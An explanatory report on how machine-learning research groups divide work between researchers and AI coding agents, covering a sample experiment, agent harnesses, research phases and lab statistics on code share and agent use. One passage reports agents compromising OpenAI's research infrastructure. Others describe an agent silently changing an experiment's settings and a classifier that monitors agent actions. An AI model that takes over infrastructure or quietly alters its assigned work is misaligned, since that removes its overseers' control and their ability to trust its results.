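# How machine-learning research groups divide work between researchers and AI coding agents

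## What does it mean for a coding agent to run experiments under human direction?

Machine learning means building software by training it on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Training produces a model. A language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, has learned to predict text. Researchers can rarely predict from theory which change will improve a model, so they run experiments in which they change something, train, measure the result and decide what to try next.

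Until about 2025 people did nearly all of this themselves. They now hand much of it to coding agents, which are language models that read and edit files, run commands and react to the results over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples, and both companies use them in their own research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on its own staff, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that a person can direct through clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up.

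The phrase "under human direction" is loose enough to cover both a person who approves every command and one who types a paragraph of instructions in the evening and reads the results the next morning. The difference is easier to see in a particular experiment.

### A small experiment, step by step

Suppose a team is training a small language model to be better at science, and somebody proposes adding research papers to the training data. *The Smol Training Playbook*, a training guide from the open-model company Hugging Face, warns that this plausible idea tends to fail and can even hurt small models. Papers contain plenty of knowledge, but their narrow academic style is far from the varied text that models learn best from. So the team has to test the idea.

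Choosing which question an experiment should answer is part of the work, and normally a person does it. An agent can search for candidate datasets or argue for using one. Models may also have some skill at choosing questions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

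The next step is to design the experiment. A full-size training run would cost too much, so the team trains smaller models instead. Hugging Face's usual one had a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained on 45 billion tokens (fragments of words), which took about a day and a half on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The team trains one small model on its existing data and a second on different data. It keeps everything else the same, because if two things change and the score rises, nobody can tell which change caused it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one recipe for the second model, with half the data from the old mixture and half from the new source. An agent can draft this design quickly, but a person has good reason to read it closely, since a flaw in the design makes every later step worthless, however well the agent carries it out.

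Someone then has to download the papers, remove leftover formatting, split the text into tokens and edit the training configuration file. This is ordinary programming and is the obvious part to give to an agent.

The training run needs monitoring. Loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, should fall smoothly, and a sudden spike can point to bad data. The Beam team used spikes to find suspect batches, then built filters to catch similar data. An agent can start the job, check the log and restart after a crash, but it can also undermine the experiment with a fix that seems helpful. If the second run keeps running out of memory, an agent might halve the batch size (the amount of data behind each update to the model) to get it going again. The two runs would then differ in batch size as well as in the change being tested.

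Once both models are ready, the team compares them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Comparing their losses would be misleading here. Hugging Face points out that a model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages because the next word in Wikipedia is easier to guess, and this doesn't make the model more capable. An agent can run the benchmarks and draw the charts, but deciding which benchmarks to trust takes judgement. Hugging Face dropped one from its usual set because the scores were too noisy.

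Suppose the model with the papers scores two percentage points higher on a science benchmark. To save time, Hugging Face used only 1,000 questions from most of its benchmarks. With *n* questions and a true accuracy of *p*, the standard error of a score is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), or about 1.6 points for 1,000 questions when *p* is one half, so a two-point difference could easily be luck. The model's random starting state and the order of the data add more noise, which is why *DataDecide* (2025), a study of how well small runs predict the best data for larger ones, repeated even its largest runs with three random seeds. An agent can do this arithmetic and launch the repeats, but researchers may not ask it to.

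Last, the team decides whether to drop the idea, try a smaller share of papers or scale up. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model will also hurt a large one, but a change that helps needs a reasonably long run before anyone should rely on it. *DataDecide* reports that the compute needed for a dependable decision depends heavily on the task the team cares about. Trying a smaller share or scaling up takes more processor time. One run of the size above takes roughly 290 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor working for one hour), so two mixtures with three seeds each take more than 1,700. Hugging Face ran over 100 such tests for SmolLM3, the model behind the guide. Together with debugging, they took 161,280 GPU-hours, 58% as much as the main training run. An agent saves researchers time on these experiments but doesn't reduce what the processors cost.

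### How a coding agent works

On its own, a language model only produces text. A coding agent is a model plus a surrounding program, the harness, that turns some of this text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness does this. The harness sends the model the person's request, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. Bolin calls the whole process, from the person's request to the final message, a turn, and one turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

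Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the agent's work as a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying results. If told to fix failing tests, the agent might run them, read the errors, find and edit the relevant files, and run the tests again. The loop works well when a failure produces an error message the model can respond to, but a badly designed experiment can run without producing one.

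Older tools could not run code and act on the results themselves. Autocomplete suggests the next few lines in the open file, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. With a chatbot, a person describes the problem, copies the code into an editor, runs it and pastes the error message back into the chat. An agent runs the code and reads the errors itself, so a person can give one instruction and leave. How much people delegate this way varies. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found around four turns in a typical session and an average of about ten agent actions per prompt, with some prompts leading to more than a hundred.

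People can supervise the agent more or less closely. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In plan mode, it explores the code and proposes changes without editing the source files. In auto mode, the default in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without consulting the person. The classifier would probably not stop a change to the experiment such as halving the batch size. In any mode, a person can interrupt the agent or type a correction while it works.

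A coding agent is also limited by its context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. Each tool's output takes up part of this window, and when it is nearly full, the harness replaces the history with a summary. Anthropic warns that instructions from early in a session can get lost this way, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file that loads with every session. In a research project, one such rule would be "never train on the test questions."

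Researchers' habits changed after the tools appeared. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on its own use of Claude, dates chatbots and copied snippets to 2023–2025 and coding agents to 2025–2026, and describes the present stage as agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Claude Code was released as a research preview in February 2025, and the command-line version of Codex followed that April. The amount of code per engineer at Anthropic began to rise during 2025. OpenAI's researchers seem to have changed their habits later. The median researcher there used agents only modestly at the start of 2026 but used them every day by mid-August. Willison (2026), a software blogger with no stake in either lab's figures, also says this way of working took off in 2026 at OpenAI and nearly everywhere else.

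### Six phases of research work

"Research" is too broad a word to describe who does what. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, proposed a finer division in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. The paper lists more than sixty tasks at frontier labs and groups them into six phases. It is modeled on O\*NET, a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. OpenAI has since sorted its own agents' output by the same phases, and the sections that follow use them as a common scale.

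| Phase | What it covers | In the data experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing to test research papers; later, whether to scale up |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Size of the stand-in model, the two mixtures, the measure of success |
| Build | Code and datasets | Cleaning the papers, editing the configuration |
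| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Launching both runs and watching the loss |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployments, outside work | Comparing scores and ruling out luck |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing up the result for the team |

Epoch AI also rated each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). Running experiments under human direction corresponds to 3 or 4 on this scale. At 3, the AI does large chunks of the task under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

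The Epoch AI piece describes its ratings as quite subjective and presents its writers' views, not the organisation's. Others divide the work differently. Chan and colleagues count writing code as part of designing an experiment, while the Epoch AI piece puts it under Build, so two sources can differ on how much "design" agents do even when they agree on the facts.

### Specifications, goals and the choice of goals

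Within any phase, the person can leave more or fewer decisions to the agent. Anthropic distinguishes three levels, based on how its employees' work changes with experience. A newcomer gets a specified task, such as repairing an export button. A more experienced employee gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide which problems deserve attention. In the data experiment, an instruction at the first level would be "train these two configurations and report these five scores". At the second, it would be "find a mixture that raises the science score without lowering the others". The third level would be deciding whether the team should work on science at all.

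Autoresearch, a small public project that AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, is a clear example of the second level. In it, an agent tries to improve the training code of a small language model. As turab45 explains in *karpathy/autoresearch*, the agent edits the code, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks how well the model predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the change if the score improved and reverts it if not, and it repeats this cycle about twelve times an hour. The human writes a text file that sets the research strategy. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* shows a series of 83 experiments in which the agent kept 15 changes. The rule for keeping changes doesn't account for noise, so a few of those 15 may have been luck.

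Anthropic runs a similar test on each new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and is no guide to real training runs, but the human comparison is on the same task. This is a strong result for pursuing a goal that someone else has set and scored, though Anthropic says large gaps remain in the models' ability to choose goals.

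The levels overlap. An agent trying to raise a science score makes dozens of smaller choices, including which results to believe. A person who sees only the final score has delegated those choices too.

### Kinds of evidence

Much of what the public knows about this division of labour comes from companies that sell AI coding agents and are describing their own staff. There are several kinds of evidence, and each has different weaknesses.

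Surveys capture what people think about their own work, including things that logs don't record. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked 349 technical workers how much more value they create with AI, which is different from how much faster they work. If a researcher uses an agent to build a dashboard that would have taken a long time by hand, but that nobody would otherwise have built, the speed gain is huge and the value gain may be small. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. METR (2026) criticised an internal staff survey at Anthropic for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier findings that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

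Usage logs give precise counts of tokens, running time, experiments or lines of code, but they barely measure the value of that activity. OpenAI acknowledges that code volume is easy to collect but hard to interpret, and its figures for "researchers" include everyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects.

A company can also have a model classify session transcripts. Anthropic had a classifier list the meaningful decisions in its 400,000 sessions and attribute each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Some of the classifier's labels can be checked against automatic records, which showed code changes in over 90% of the sessions it marked as creating or modifying code. Anthropic could not see whether anybody used the code afterwards, and the sessions came from users in general,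 not only researchers.

A randomised trial can isolate the effect of AI by randomly assigning which tasks people do with it and which without. METR's 2025 trial is the best reason to distrust self-reports. Experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had sped them up, as Bowley (2026) recounts in *METR's developer productivity research*. The tools in that trial are long out of date, and repeating it has proved difficult. By February 2026, METR (2026) considered the data from its follow-up unreliable. More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI, a pay cut had probably changed who signed up, and the time records were unreliable for people who ran several agents at once.

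Benchmarks test what an agent can do alone on a prepared task, so they leave out the vague objectives and long time spans of real research. First-hand accounts give details that all other kinds of evidence lack, such as why a researcher stopped checking something, but they can't show how common an experience is. For example, one Anthropic employee said in spring 2026 that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months, but this is one person's experience, and the company chose the quotation.

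## How much of the code in frontier labs do agents now write?

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. No other frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models) seems to have published such a clearly defined share. OpenAI measures its researchers' use of agents by cost and running time, and Google gives one percentage for the whole company. None of these figures covers only the code that researchers write for experiments, which matters most here.

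### Anthropic's staff in August 2025

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were its most capable models. It also interviewed 53 of them and used an automated tool to analyse 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that respondents used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier.

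Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked people what percentage of their work "involved Claude/other AI tools" 12 months earlier, and offered five answers, each covering 20 percentage points. The average of 28% is therefore less precise than it looks, and it depends on people remembering how they worked a year before. "Involved" is also broad enough to include using Claude to understand existing code, which 42% of respondents did every day and which may not produce any new code.

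The sample probably leaned towards enthusiasts. Anthropic got 68 responses by posting the survey in internal Slack channels and another 64 by messaging 207 people on 20 teams, a response rate of 31%. It then interviewed the first 53 people who replied. The form asked for respondents' names, and Anthropic acknowledges that employees may have exaggerated the benefits of their employer's product. The transcripts can't be used to check the reported increase, because Anthropic sampled them in a way that shows changes in the mix of tasks but not in the total amount of work done with Claude. A large rise in use is plausible, but the exact doubling is less certain.

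### Share of merged code

The 80% figure, from the June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, measures only the share of lines of code merged to production at Anthropic that the company can attribute to Claude. That share was in the low single digits before Claude Code's preview release in February 2025. The known errors mostly make the current figure too low. The attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include automatically generated code that no person typed.

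People at Anthropic had been giving much looser figures for over a year. In March 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. That October he told an interviewer that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he said it was true of many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an outside check based partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, estimated that AI wrote about half of the company's merged lines.

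Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). A company spokesperson put the figure at 70% to 90%. AI wrote 100% of Cherny's own code, but he builds a software product, so his experience isn't direct evidence about research.

| Date | Share of Anthropic's code written by AI | What the figure covers | Source |
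|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Merged code, outside estimate | Redwood Research |
| October 2025 | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Any useful code, including scripts run once | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" | Undefined, from Cherny | Nolan |
| January 2026 | 70–90% | Company-wide, from a spokesperson | Nolan |
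| May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | 90% or more | Leadership's estimate, including scripts and experimental code | Anthropic |

The figures disagree much less when they use the same definition. The three figures for merged code rise from almost nothing to about half and then to over 80%, which is believable. Most of the higher figures include throwaway code or have no definition.

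Agents' share of code can rise while people keep writing code themselves. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times the engineer's total daily output in 2024; at 90%, the remainder would be 0.8 times. In either case, most of Claude's code adds to what engineers used to produce. These figures don't measure how much people still type, because some of the remainder is automatically generated. Redwood Research argued in 2025 that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code, which raises AI's share of the total much faster than it raises useful output.

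Google's figures go back further. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported the latest figure, 75%, in April. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives the earlier figures as 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025, with human developers reviewing the code. The 2024 figure predates both Claude Code and Codex, so much of that 25% probably came from autocomplete and similar tools. A few months later, Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was still in the low single digits. The gap is more likely due to the two companies counting different things than to Google being so far ahead.

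The Google percentages also cover the whole company, and there seems to be no public figure for its AI lab, Google DeepMind. The Decoder mentions a report that some DeepMind employees may use Claude Code, but not how much code it writes for them.

Meta's published figures are targets. MobileSyrup, a technology news site, reports that Meta wanted 55% of software engineers' code changes in some of its organisations to be "agent-assisted" in the last quarter of 2025. For 2026, Meta expected 65% of the engineers in one organisation to write 75% of their code with AI. A target shows what managers want, and it can raise the measured share if engineers use AI partly to meet it. All of these companies are American, and their figures don't show how much code agents write at Chinese labs such as DeepSeek.

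### Spending, running time and parallel agents

OpenAI's September 2026 report on its research organisation, *Research acceleration*, addresses the question indirectly, by measuring how much researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference (running a trained model) per day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. As Fortune (2026) pointed out, that is more than ten times the median, so the heaviest users are a poor guide to a typical researcher's day.

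Fortune described these sums as computing costs, but OpenAI calculated them at the API prices it charges outside developers, and its own costs are presumably lower. Its researchers don't face those prices either. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex usage logs, notes that OpenAI sets no limits on how much AI its staff use. At $600 a day, 250 working days would come to $150,000 per researcher. An outside group paying that much might skip many of the tasks that OpenAI researchers readily give to agents.

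OpenAI also compares the agents' running time with human working time. Until June 2026, the research organisation's agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays per human workday, or about 25 hours for every eight hours of human work.

The September figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures running time, not output, so it doesn't mean that agents did the work of three extra researchers. An agent can write a working program in a few minutes or spend an hour repeating a fix that will never work, and the second adds more running time. Running time can also include waiting. In the Codex study, Johnston and colleagues counted gaps of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses and removed longer ones, which usually meant that the agent was paused or waiting for a person. Under that rule, an agent in Karpathy's autoresearch loop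 would count as running throughout every five-minute training run, even though it mostly has nothing to do until the run ends. If the September figure follows the same rule, it includes some time when agents were waiting for computations to finish.

The total also doesn't show how widely agent use varies between people. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee across all departments had Codex running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile were averaging about 71 hours a day, which is possible because Johnston and colleagues added up the hours of agents running at the same time.

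Running several agents at once has become normal at OpenAI. In the week before 11 June, 28.6% of Codex users there had five or more agents working simultaneously at some point, and only 10.7% never had more than one. At business customers, 67.4% of Codex users never had more than one. These figures reflect each user's peak, and an overlap of just over 30 seconds was enough to count, so they don't show that anyone supervised five agents all day.

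The September report adds that a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once. OpenAI counts each person's daily peak and includes subagents, which are agents that another agent starts. A researcher who gives a single instruction can therefore count as running four or more agents if the agent splits the job among enough subagents, and may not notice that it has.

By June, OpenAI's workers had moved almost all of their AI use from the chatbot to the agent. Codex accounted for 99.8% of the output tokens they generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined, compared with 63.3% among users at business customers. These percentages don't show how much of the code agents wrote, because they exclude code that people typed themselves.

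OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary of the Codex study, reports that the research department's median use in June 2026 was 56 times its level in November 2025. The figure was 27 times for engineering and 13 times for legal staff. Use is measured in output tokens, which cover all the text the models produced, including plans and explanations as well as code.

Part of the 56-fold rise reflects a low starting point. The average OpenAI engineer had moved most of their AI use to Codex by December 2025, while the median researcher was still using agents only modestly at the start of 2026. Switching from a chatbot to an agent also raises the count, because an agent that works through a task in many steps produces far more text than a chatbot that answers one question. Johnston and colleagues list both this switch and more intensive use later on as causes of the growth.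 The rise is good evidence that researchers' habits changed quickly, but the study doesn't claim that they got 56 times as much done, and the figure would be poor evidence for that.

The September report's broad definition of "researcher" matters here too, because OpenAI also counts people who build research infrastructure. They may well use agents more than the people who design experiments, which would put the median for experimenters below $600. The published figures don't separate the groups, so that median could also be higher. The figures cover most, but not all, of the organisation's agent use.

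### Can the labs' own figures be trusted?

Anthropic and OpenAI sell these agents, which creates a real conflict of interest. OpenAI repeated the 3.1 agent-workdays figure in a later post about what customers can do with its models, shortly after explaining that its pricing lets customers spend more as they find more value. The Codex study has university names on its first page, but four of its six authors were OpenAI employees and the other two were professors working for OpenAI as paid contractors.

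Redwood Research argued that Amodei had reason to round up to 90% because he had made a public prediction and Anthropic benefits when AI progress looks fast. It advised distrusting offhand remarks of this kind and giving more weight to precise claims in formal documents. The May 2026 figure is better by that standard because Anthropic says which lines it counted and describes the count's limitations. But companies still choose which well-defined numbers to publish, and outsiders don't see the others.

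Outsiders also can't repeat the count, because the labs' codebases are private. Anyone can attempt a similar estimate with public code. Nolan cites a January 2026 study in *Science* which found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions in American code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Other evidence from inside the labs is also hard for outsiders to check. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR observed that the report relied substantially on evidence the public cannot see, including the staff survey that METR criticised, although Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR. Outside scrutiny is increasing. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI research and development had accelerated at Anthropic in October 2026, although this is a different measure from the share of code written by AI.

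None of this casts doubt on the basic finding. Redwood Research set out to correct an exaggeration and still concluded that AI was writing about half of Anthropic's merged code in October 2025. A rise to over 80% in the next seven months, as the models improved, is plausible even if one puts little trust in Anthropic's marketing.

### What about experiment code?

Merged code is a poor sample of research code. In the data experiment described earlier, a researcher might use a script just once to strip the formatting from thousands of papers. That script would probably never enter the shared codebase, so Anthropic's 80% figure would not cover it.

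Indirect evidence suggests that agents also write a large share of experimental and throwaway code. The estimate of 90% or more from Anthropic's leadership explicitly includes scripts and experimental code, and Redwood Research's estimate rises when it includes scripts that run once. In the 2025 interviews, one employee told Anthropic that throwaway debugging or research code "goes straight to Claude". In the transcripts from that August, Claude's pre-training team used Claude Code mainly to build new features (54.6% of its use), and much of this was running extra experiments.

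OpenAI's evidence is similar. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category of its researchers' agent output in January 2026 and has grown since. Nolan reported that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, said that January that AI wrote all of their code.

The leadership figure has no published method, the training team's percentage describes what the team used Claude for rather than who wrote its code, and Roon is one person. None of these sources measures the share of a lab's experiment code that agents write. There is documentation that agents write most of the merged code at Anthropic, but the claim that they write most of the experiment code there and at OpenAI is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because throwaway code has to meet lower standards than production code, and researchers who let agents write most of their production code are unlikely to write the disposable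 scripts themselves. The public figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are too broad or too vague to support the same conclusion.

Even an exact count would not show how much lines of code differ in importance. The employee who sent throwaway code straight to Claude kept conceptually difficult code and design problems for themselves. In the data experiment, an agent could write 99% of the code, including a cleaning script that might run to several hundred lines, without choosing the two numbers in a configuration file that set the training data to half old and half new.

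## Which research tasks do researchers delegate, and which do they keep?

Researchers delegate most of their programming to agents and, since early 2026, a growing share of the work of keeping experiments running. They keep most decisions about what to study. Researchers and agents seem to share the design of experiments and the analysis of results, though there is much less evidence for this.

Most public evidence comes from OpenAI's classification of agent use in its research organisation, Anthropic's 2025 study of its own staff, and its later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Only OpenAI's classification covers a research organisation by itself, but it is the hardest of the three to interpret because it counts tokens.

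### What OpenAI's token counts show

OpenAI sorted the tokens its researchers' coding agents wrote from January to August 2026 into Epoch AI's six phases. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. Every category then grew, notably technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the tokens in August.

OpenAI concludes that researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. The counts are better evidence that the tasks are getting longer than that they are getting higher-level. An agent that watches a training run overnight works for longer than one that writes a function, but it doesn't make more of the decisions about the research.

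The planning figure can't establish that people make nearly all the important decisions, though they may well do so. It is a count of tokens, and a decision takes very few words. Suppose an agent in the data experiment writes 200 tokens about which mixture to test and then 19,800 tokens of code and commands. Planning makes up 1% of its output whether the researcher had already chosen the mixture or the agent suggested it and the researcher approved the suggestion without reading it.

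Token counts also miss a lot of planning that happens away from any agent, such as when two researchers settle on a direction over lunch. They overstate monitoring, because each check of the log adds tokens even when nothing has happened. One uneventful night of monitoring can use more tokens than the decision to launch the run.

Token counts rose in every category, so agents probably wrote more about planning in August than in January, even though planning remained a tiny share of a much larger total. These counts show which kinds of task reach agents, but finding out who makes the decisions requires other evidence.

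### Deciding and designing

The main evidence on the first phase, deciding what to work on, is OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities. This is plausible, but it is the company's description of itself and is not supported by any measurement. One example of this kind of decision comes from the summer of 2026.

On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it added restrictions on one model, Astra, because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose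 by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

Choosing what to do with the processors is among the most important decisions a lab makes, but it would barely affect a count of agent tokens. OpenAI mentions reports of researchers finding other uses for the compute, but doesn't say whether they asked agents for advice. Even if the researchers made the final decision, agents may have supplied most of the reasoning.

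It is less clear whether researchers delegate experiment design or keep it. Anthropic found in August 2025 that high-level design and planning was among the tasks for which its staff used Claude least often, and staff reported the smallest productivity gains there. Its transcripts seem to conflict with this, because the share of Claude Code use that involved designing or planning code rose from 1.0% in February 2025 to 9.9% in August.

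These findings are compatible, because a tenfold rise from 1% still leaves a small share, and planning code is different from designing an experiment. A researcher might decide to use two datasets, then have an agent work out how the program should load them. Anthropic acknowledges that the rise may also come from teams adopting the tool for different kinds of work. And a person who asks for a plan before letting the agent edit anything may be doing so to keep control.

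OpenAI's "minimal" share for planning is also consistent with Anthropic's 9.9%. Anthropic counted transcripts, so a short planning session counted as much as a long coding session. OpenAI counted tokens, which gives long coding sessions far more weight, and its category was high-level planning rather than the planning of code. Neither result measures how often an agent chooses what an experiment compares, the part of design that matters most to a researcher.

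### Building

The evidence for delegation is strongest for coding. Besides the counts of merged code, Anthropic's 2025 survey found that debugging was the most common daily use of Claude, reported by 55% of respondents, while 37% used it every day to implement new features. These percentages measure how often people used Claude for a kind of work, not how much of that work Claude did. Someone who gives Claude every bug but meets only one a week would not be counted in the 55%.

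The transcripts suggest that people were moving from small repairs to larger pieces of work. New features accounted for 14.3% of Claude Code use in February 2025 and 36.9% six months later. Anthropic's automated ratings of task complexity, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from an average of 3.2 to 3.8. A typical task rated 3.2 was troubleshooting errors loading Python modules, while a typical task rated 3.8 was building and tuning a caching system, which stores computed results for reuse. The transcripts show a change in the mix of tasks, not in the total amount of work.

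Claude Code users in general show a similar shift. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, the share devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. Each session received a single label, so a session in which an agent wrote a program, broke it and repaired it probably counted as building. Better models may also have left fewer bugs to fix in later sessions. Both explanations seem more likely than a return to fixing bugs by hand.

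Epoch AI's Build phase covers both datasets and code, but there is much less evidence about datasets. An agent that writes a filter for web pages is doing a programming task, but the choice of what to remove, such as pages with a lot of profanity or pages under 200 words, shapes what the model learns. The figures for code don't show who makes those choices.

### Running experiments

An agent is well suited to monitoring a training run because it can check the log every few minutes all night, and most of what it finds will be routine.

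OpenAI's token counts show that researchers gave agents much more of this work during 2026, but they don't measure how much authority researchers gave them with it. A single monitoring session could include both restarting a crashed job, which is routine, and stopping a run that has already used thousands of GPU-hours, which is closer to the first-phase work of deciding what to continue.

The evidence is better for technical help, because it comes from how often researchers ask their colleagues for it. OpenAI found that new posts per day declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another human-run channel. Several teams had also been holding office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions and now spends the time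 on other improvements to its systems.

This decline is more persuasive than a rise in tokens, since agents could produce any amount of advice without researchers needing their colleagues less. OpenAI's explanation, which it presents as anecdotal, is that agents are very good at troubleshooting its research infrastructure. Improvements to the infrastructure could also explain some of the decline, because researchers would have had fewer problems to ask about. But tokens for technical help rose over the same months, so many of the questions probably went to agents instead.

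Among Claude Code users more broadly, operating software (deploying and configuring it, running pipelines and monitoring systems) grew from 14% to 21% of sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Most of that work is unrelated to training models, but the shift is in the same direction.

### Analysing and communicating

In the data experiment, analysis includes both charting the benchmark scores and deciding whether a two-point difference is real. Researchers clearly delegate the charting. At Anthropic in August 2025, the teams that used Claude Code most for front-end development (the parts of software that people see and click on) were Alignment & Safety and Post-training. This work was outside the two research teams' main expertise and made up only 7.5% and 7.4% of their use, but it often involved building visualisations of their data.

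There is little direct evidence on whether researchers or agents interpret charts. Data science was one of the less frequent uses in the survey, although Anthropic thinks this is probably because fewer people do it. OpenAI says people judge which results to pursue, but an agent could still write the first interpretation for a person to accept or reject. How often researchers ask for such interpretations also doesn't show how much they trust them.

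Of the six phases, communication has the weakest evidence. It covers findings, feedback, status and decisions. An agent that has just run an experiment can easily draft a status update, but telling a colleague that six months of work should stop is much harder to delegate. Anthropic's staff mentioned documentation as useful but tedious work that they now did with Claude. Among Claude Code users generally, writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% of sessions to 20% in the seven months to April 2026, but that category includes business presentations and much else. OpenAI reports growth in every category of research activity without singling out communication.

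Epoch AI raises the possibility that future AI systems will not need to write memos summarising their findings, because they could have other ways of communicating with each other. The task could then disappear without anyone automating it in the usual sense, which could make this phase harder to track.

### Why researchers hand a task over

In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic's staff reported using Claude heavily, but more than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to it.

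On its form, Anthropic asked people what percentage of their work they "could currently fully delegate", so the answers are about what was possible, which may differ from what people did. The lowest answer, 0–20%, covers both people who could delegate nothing and people who could delegate almost a day's work a week. The form also didn't define "fully delegate", so some respondents may have taken it to mean no checking and others light checking. Even so, people seem to have checked or steered most of the work they did with Claude.

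In the interviews, Anthropic's employees gave fairly consistent reasons for delegating tasks to Claude. They delegated work that was easy to check, well defined or separate from the rest of a project. They also delegated code whose quality didn't matter much, work they found tedious, and simple problems in areas they didn't know well. One employee didn't know Git (a system for tracking changes to code) or Linux well, so they gave Claude most infrastructure problems, which were rarely difficult.

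Most of these reasons come down to time. Let *c* be the time a person would need to do the task alone, *p* the time to explain it to the agent, *v* the time to check the result and *r* the expected time spent on repairs. Delegating saves time when

*p* + *v* + *r* < *c*

One employee said Claude was amazing wherever "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort", or where *v* is small relative to *c*. Another wouldn't bother with Claude for a task of less than ten minutes, where *c* is so small that explaining the task takes up the time saved. A third described a "cold start problem", where *p* is too large because explaining everything they knew about their team's code that Claude didn't would take longer than doing the work.

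The inequality also helps to explain why some staff used Claude mainly outside their expertise and others mainly within it. Working in an unfamiliar area raises *c*, which favours delegation, but it also raises *v*, because a person who couldn't have written the code will struggle to check it. A security engineer described a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might propose. Someone without that engineer's experience might have accepted it.

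Tedium is a separate reason to delegate, because a person may hand off a boring task even if doing so saves no time. One employee said that the more excited they were about a task, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. But tedium can't be the main reason for most of the delegation. On average, respondents said they wouldn't have enjoyed 44% of their Claude-assisted work, which implies they would have enjoyed more than half of it. Some of the work wouldn't have been done at all without Claude.

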